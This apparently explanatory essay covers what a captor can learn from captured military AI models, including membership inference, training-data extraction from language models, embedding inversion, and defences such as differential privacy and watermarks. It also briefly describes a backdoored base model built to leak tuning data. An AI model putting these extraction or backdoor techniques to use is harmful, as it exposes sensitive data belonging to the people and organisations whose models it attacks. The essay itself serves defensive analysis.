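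How useful an imitation is depends on what the captor wants it for. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, an imitation can faithfully reproduce an inaccurate model, or be accurate while drawing the line between classes in different places from the original. A captor who wants a detector for their own drones needs an accurate imitation, but one who wants to design patches that hide trucks from the original model needs an imitation that makes the same mistakes. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, so their figures are little help in judging how well an imitation would work for designing patches.

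### What battlefield pictures are worth

Most of a military detector's value therefore comes from the labelled pictures its developers added, and Ukraine has the best-known collection. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported in September that Britain had become the first foreign country with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training drone models. The platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shahed drones and other subjects.

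A rough calculation shows what such a collection costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs 30 seconds to draw and label the boxes in one frame:

```
5,000,000 frames × 30 seconds ≈ 41,700 hours
at 2,000 hours a year         ≈ 21 years of work for one person
at $10 an hour                ≈ $417,000
```

A state could easily pay for that. Collecting the pictures is harder, since someone has to fly cameras over a defended front for years and lose many of them. The footage must also be annotated. *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Annotated frames are scarce by comparison, since 5 million of them would last only about 46 hours at 30 frames a second.

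According to Livingstone, Ukraine anonymises the pictures, releases them after a delay, and makes British companies work inside a secure system from which they cannot download the collection. Those companies will presumably want to put the models they train there on drones, so the restrictions make sense only if a finished model reveals much less than the pictures do.

### Copies of language models

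A captured language model built on open weights likewise exposes only what the tuning added. Capturing EdgeRunner 20B would save the enemy the work of assembling 1.6 million training records and give them a model familiar with American military terms, which could help their staff translate or summarise captured American documents. It would not give them a stronger general-purpose model.

The weights of a closed frontier model would be a much larger loss. The captor could use the model for programming, planning or cyber-attacks, and could retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions. OpenAI implied in an announcement about its military contracts that the contracts do not allow edge deployment. Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models on their own premises, including on systems cut off from outside networks. Such systems need data-centre hardware, which an enemy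 is less likely to capture than a carry-on-size server. If hardware improves enough to fit a frontier model into a command vehicle, the developer will have much more to lose from the vehicle's capture than the army.

### Was this picture in the training set?

A membership inference attack determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to respond differently to examples they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the attack on commercial services, using only the models' answers.

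Park and Kang (2020) adapted membership inference to object detectors in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*. They trained a stand-in detector, so they knew which pictures it had been trained on. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and these boxes bunch together on its training pictures. Park and Kang drew the stand-in's boxes on a blank canvas, brighter where it was more confident, and trained an image classifier to recognize which canvases came from training pictures. They then ran this classifier on the target detector's boxes. In the first three rows of the table, guessing would be right half the time.

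| Target detector | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Attack correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, trained with little variation | 92.3 | 59.3 | 89.9% |
| SSD, trained normally | 90.3 | 74.3 | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.2 | 71.8 | 67.4% |
| SSD for pedestrians | 90.9 | 88.2 | 71.4% |

The attack worked best on the detector that did much worse on new pictures than on its training pictures, a sign that it had overfitted. This is a concern for developers who train on small datasets, as many in Ukraine prefer to do. The pedestrian result is weaker than it looks because about two thirds of those test pictures came from the training set, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 68%.

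The captor also needs data like the owner's. When Park and Kang trained the stand-in on a different collection from the owner's, the attack still worked if both collections were ordinary photographs, but it did about as well as random guessing if one was made up of artificial text images.

For most military purposes, 71% is too low. Suppose a captor has 10,000 pictures, 100 of which were in the training set, and the attack is right 71% of the time on both kinds:

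```
training pictures it flags:             100 × 0.71 =    71
other pictures it flags by mistake:   9,900 × 0.29 = 2,871
chance that a flagged picture was used:  71 ÷ 2,942 ≈ 2.4%
```

Testing a whole batch is more informative. If all 100 pictures came from one camera that the captor suspects the enemy has hacked, about 71 flags would suggest that the enemy trained on them, which would mean the camera was compromised. About 29 flags would suggest that the enemy did not train on them. This assumes that mistakes on different pictures are independent, which is doubtful for frames of the same scene.

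A captor who holds the model's weights can better determine whether a given picture was in its training set. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) probed the internal layers of image classifiers and reported large improvements at low false-alarm rates. Low rates matter most when few of the captor's pictures were in the training set. They did not test object detectors.

Defending a model against patches also conflicts with protecting its training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, reports that models trained to resist adversarial pictures are more vulnerable to membership inference, and that the leak grows with their robustness. For a detector of common vehicles, resisting patches is probably more important than hiding which pictures the developers used.

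### Rebuilding pictures from weights

Reconstruction would be more damaging, because the captor would recover pictures they had never seen. In 2022, Niv Haim and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel rebuilt recognisable training pictures from the weights of small classifiers, but those classifiers had trained on only a few hundred tiny pictures. A detector trained on a large collection has too little room to store it:

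```
7,000,000 bytes of weights ÷ 5,000,000 frames = 1.4 bytes per frame
```

A model could still memorise a few unusual pictures, but the detector's class list and behaviour are likely to reveal more. The captor's laboratory can test the detector on pictures of the captor's own vehicles, taken from different heights and in different weather, and learn which vehicles the owner had studied well.

### Text that a language model has memorised

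Language models have far more room. EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records would take up 1.6 gigabytes if each were a kilobyte long, while the model takes up 10 gigabytes. Researchers have shown that models do store text. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (*Memorization*, 2025) gave a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights the first 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and it reproduced the whole book with very high similarity. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also found heavy memorisation of some other books.

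Ma and colleagues found that extraction worked better for popular books, which probably appear many times in the training data. A field report that appears once is much less likely to be recovered. But developers who turn one manual into hundreds of questions and answers repeat its contents many times, which could make it easier to extract.

A captor who doesn't know how a document begins can still prompt the model to reproduce some of its tuning data. During tuning, developers add special markers that show where a user's turn begins, and the model learns to associate them with the tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model OLMo 2 only the opening marker, and it wrote questions and answers, some almost identical to its training examples. Cloud services normally stop users from doing this, but anyone with the weights can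 enter the markers directly.

Barbero and colleagues then trained a smaller model on about 930,000 extracted examples. On six of eight benchmarks, it beat or came within a point of a model trained on the real data. It did much worse at following instructions, scoring 50% against 66%. They had cleaned the extracted examples with Gemini 2.5, a stronger model, which may have helped. Even so, their experiment suggests that a captor could recover much of what a model learned in tuning without having the original records.

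#### Comparing a tuned model with its public base

When the starting model is public, a captor can run both versions and look at the difference. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, started each model on an empty or vague opening such as "The" and chose each next token by a score that rises when the tuned model favours the token more than the base does:

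```
score = (probability in tuned model)² ÷ (probability in base model)
```

Suppose both models give "road" a 2% chance, while the tuned model gives a village's name 0.5% and the base model gives it only 0.01%. Normal sampling from the tuned model would produce "road" four times as often as the village's name. The scores are 0.02 for "road" and 0.25 for the name, so sampling by score produces the name about twelve times as often as "road".

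The researchers tested this on 20 models that others had tuned on documents full of invented facts, such as a false drug approval. An AI system summarised the output, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two specific facts. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. Without the comparison, the average for the largest model, with 32 billion weights, fell to 1.8. The method also recovered things the developers had not meant to teach. One was an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who kept appearing because the AI that wrote the training documents had used her name repeatedly.

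These models had learned a few facts from many documents, which makes recovery easier than it would be with 1.6 million varied records. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison by running the original and tuned models over ordinary web text and counting the tokens whose probability tuning had raised most. They could still identify the tuning topic when developers had mixed in twice as much unrelated text. This method gives the captor only the subjects of the training data, but a list that includes a particular river or type of missile could be revealing.

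In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the change in weights between a base model and its tuned version. They calculated how each document in a public collection would shift the base model's weights, then chose documents whose combined shift pointed towards the tuned model. A new model trained on 1,000 of the chosen documents classified news stories with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real data. On two other tasks, models trained on the chosen documents scored 17 and 28 points lower than models trained on the real data. The documents came from Wikipedia, so the method produces a substitute for the training data and does not reveal secret records.

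#### Conflicting results on small add-ons

Developers often tune a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents memorisation. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA tuning "highly resistant to data extraction attacks". *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that LoRA did not prevent memorisation in a model trained for 20 passes over a list linking names to identity numbers.

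Both can be right, because the attacks and training differed. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studied tests in which an auditor plants invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data and tries to extract them from the model. It concludes that low risk under one test is not enough evidence of low risk under another, and that adding more canaries can greatly increase memorisation. An official who approves a model after one such test should therefore assume that an enemy will try other attacks.

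The supplier of a base model can make its later tuning data easier to extract. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a base model with a hidden backdoor that, after tuning, makes it repeat user questions from the tuning data on request. The supplier still needs access to the tuned model, which it could get from a captured server. An army that tunes a downloaded model should therefore consider who published it.

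### The documents beside the model

A captor who finds a command-post server's drive unlocked usually doesn't need to recover training data from the model. They can read the orders and reports in full, in the document store or in the search index's copies, without wondering whether the model invented a detail.

Logs can hold another copy of the documents' text, because each prompt includes the passages the software retrieved for it. If the server logs complete prompts, pieces of an order may remain there after staff delete it from the store. The prompts also link each question to the passages retrieved for it, which the documents alone would not reveal. Logging only the time, user and document number would preserve much of the audit record without the text.

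Deleting the passages but keeping the index does not solve the problem either. To find passages by meaning, the software converts each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In 2023 Morris and two of the same colleagues, with Volodymyr Kuleshov, showed how to turn embeddings back into text. Their program guesses a passage, compares the guess's embedding with the stored one, corrects the guess and repeats. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, but a much smaller share of longer ones.

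Thirty-two tokens are about two dozen words, enough to name a unit, a place and a time. The method requires many embeddings from the same embedding model, and a captured server contains that model. A captor can also test guesses. If the embedding of "the brigade will cross the river at the northern bridge" is closer to a stored embedding than that of the same sentence about the southern bridge, the captor has a strong clue. Units should therefore encrypt and erase the index as carefully as the documents.

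### Limiting what a model reveals

The surest way to keep a record out of a captured model is to leave it out of the training data. Software can remove names, coordinates and repeated passages, but people have to decide what else to remove. Removing data also leaves less information in the model.

Differential privacy allows developers to train on sensitive records while limiting the influence of any one of them. During training, the software caps how far each record can move the weights, then adds random noise. The guarantee compares training with and without a given record:

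```
chance of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ
```

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When Park and Kang added enough noise to their detector, membership inference fell from 71% to 50%, no better than guessing, but the detector's accuracy on new pictures also fell from 74 to 67. Their ε was in the hundreds of millions, too large to guarantee any protection, so the only evidence of protection is their test against that one attack.

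Ahmed, Anisi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Federated Fine Tuning of Large Language Models*, found that privacy measures barely reduced the accuracy of a small language model that turns spoken-style instructions into drone commands. In a test with five simulated drones, its commands scored 0.861 for similarity to the correct ones, against 0.862 without the measures. The privacy parameter ε was 8, which allows a result to be almost 3,000 times as likely with a given record in the training data as without it. The researchers describe the added noise as negligible, which helps explain why the accuracy held up. The similarity score does not measure how much training data an attacker could extract.

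Another defence, described in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, smooths the finished model's predictions. In five of six tests, planted secrets were about as hard to recover as random ones, and general reasoning and instruction-following held up. But a captor who can change the software may be able to switch off any step that runs after the model, so the smoothing needs to be built into the weights on the device.

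It is usually better to keep mission data out of the model's weights. A language model can instead read this week's orders from an encrypted store, which staff can erase immediately by deleting its key. Removing an order from trained weights is difficult and hard to verify. With a store, access rules can also limit each user to the documents they need. However, the store contains the exact text of the orders, so protection depends on someone erasing it in time.

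LoRA is a compromise for knowledge that has to be in the weights, because it can store that knowledge in a small add-on separate from the main model. In the drone-command experiment, the full model took up about 4.4 gigabytes and the add-on about 18 megabytes. A unit could leave a public model on the server permanently, encrypt a sensitive add-on under its own key, and load the add-on only for the operation that needs it.

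### Watermarks

A watermark can help an owner show that someone copied a model. Developers train the model to give chosen wrong answers to a few secret pictures, and later show those pictures to a suspected copy. With 20 possible labels and ten secret pictures, an unrelated model that guessed at random would give all ten chosen answers about once in 10 trillion tries. The real chance is higher because unrelated models can make the same mistakes, but a full match would still be strong evidence of copying.

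*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) notes that theft is hard to prevent because a model has to reveal some information to its users. Watermarks don't prevent theft, and they may not survive every kind of copying. Li and colleagues argue that a copy trained on a detector's outputs for ordinary images learns too little about the original to inherit its watermark. Retraining stolen weights could also weaken the watermark.

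An army cannot sue an enemy for copying its model, but it may want to know which loss led to the copy. If developers put a different mark in the model for each batch of drones, the mark in a copy found in a Russian weapon could show whether the model came from a drone lost in Ukraine or one that Iran had captured and passed on. To check the mark, the owner would first have to capture the weapon and get its model running, and by then the enemy might have been using the copy for months.
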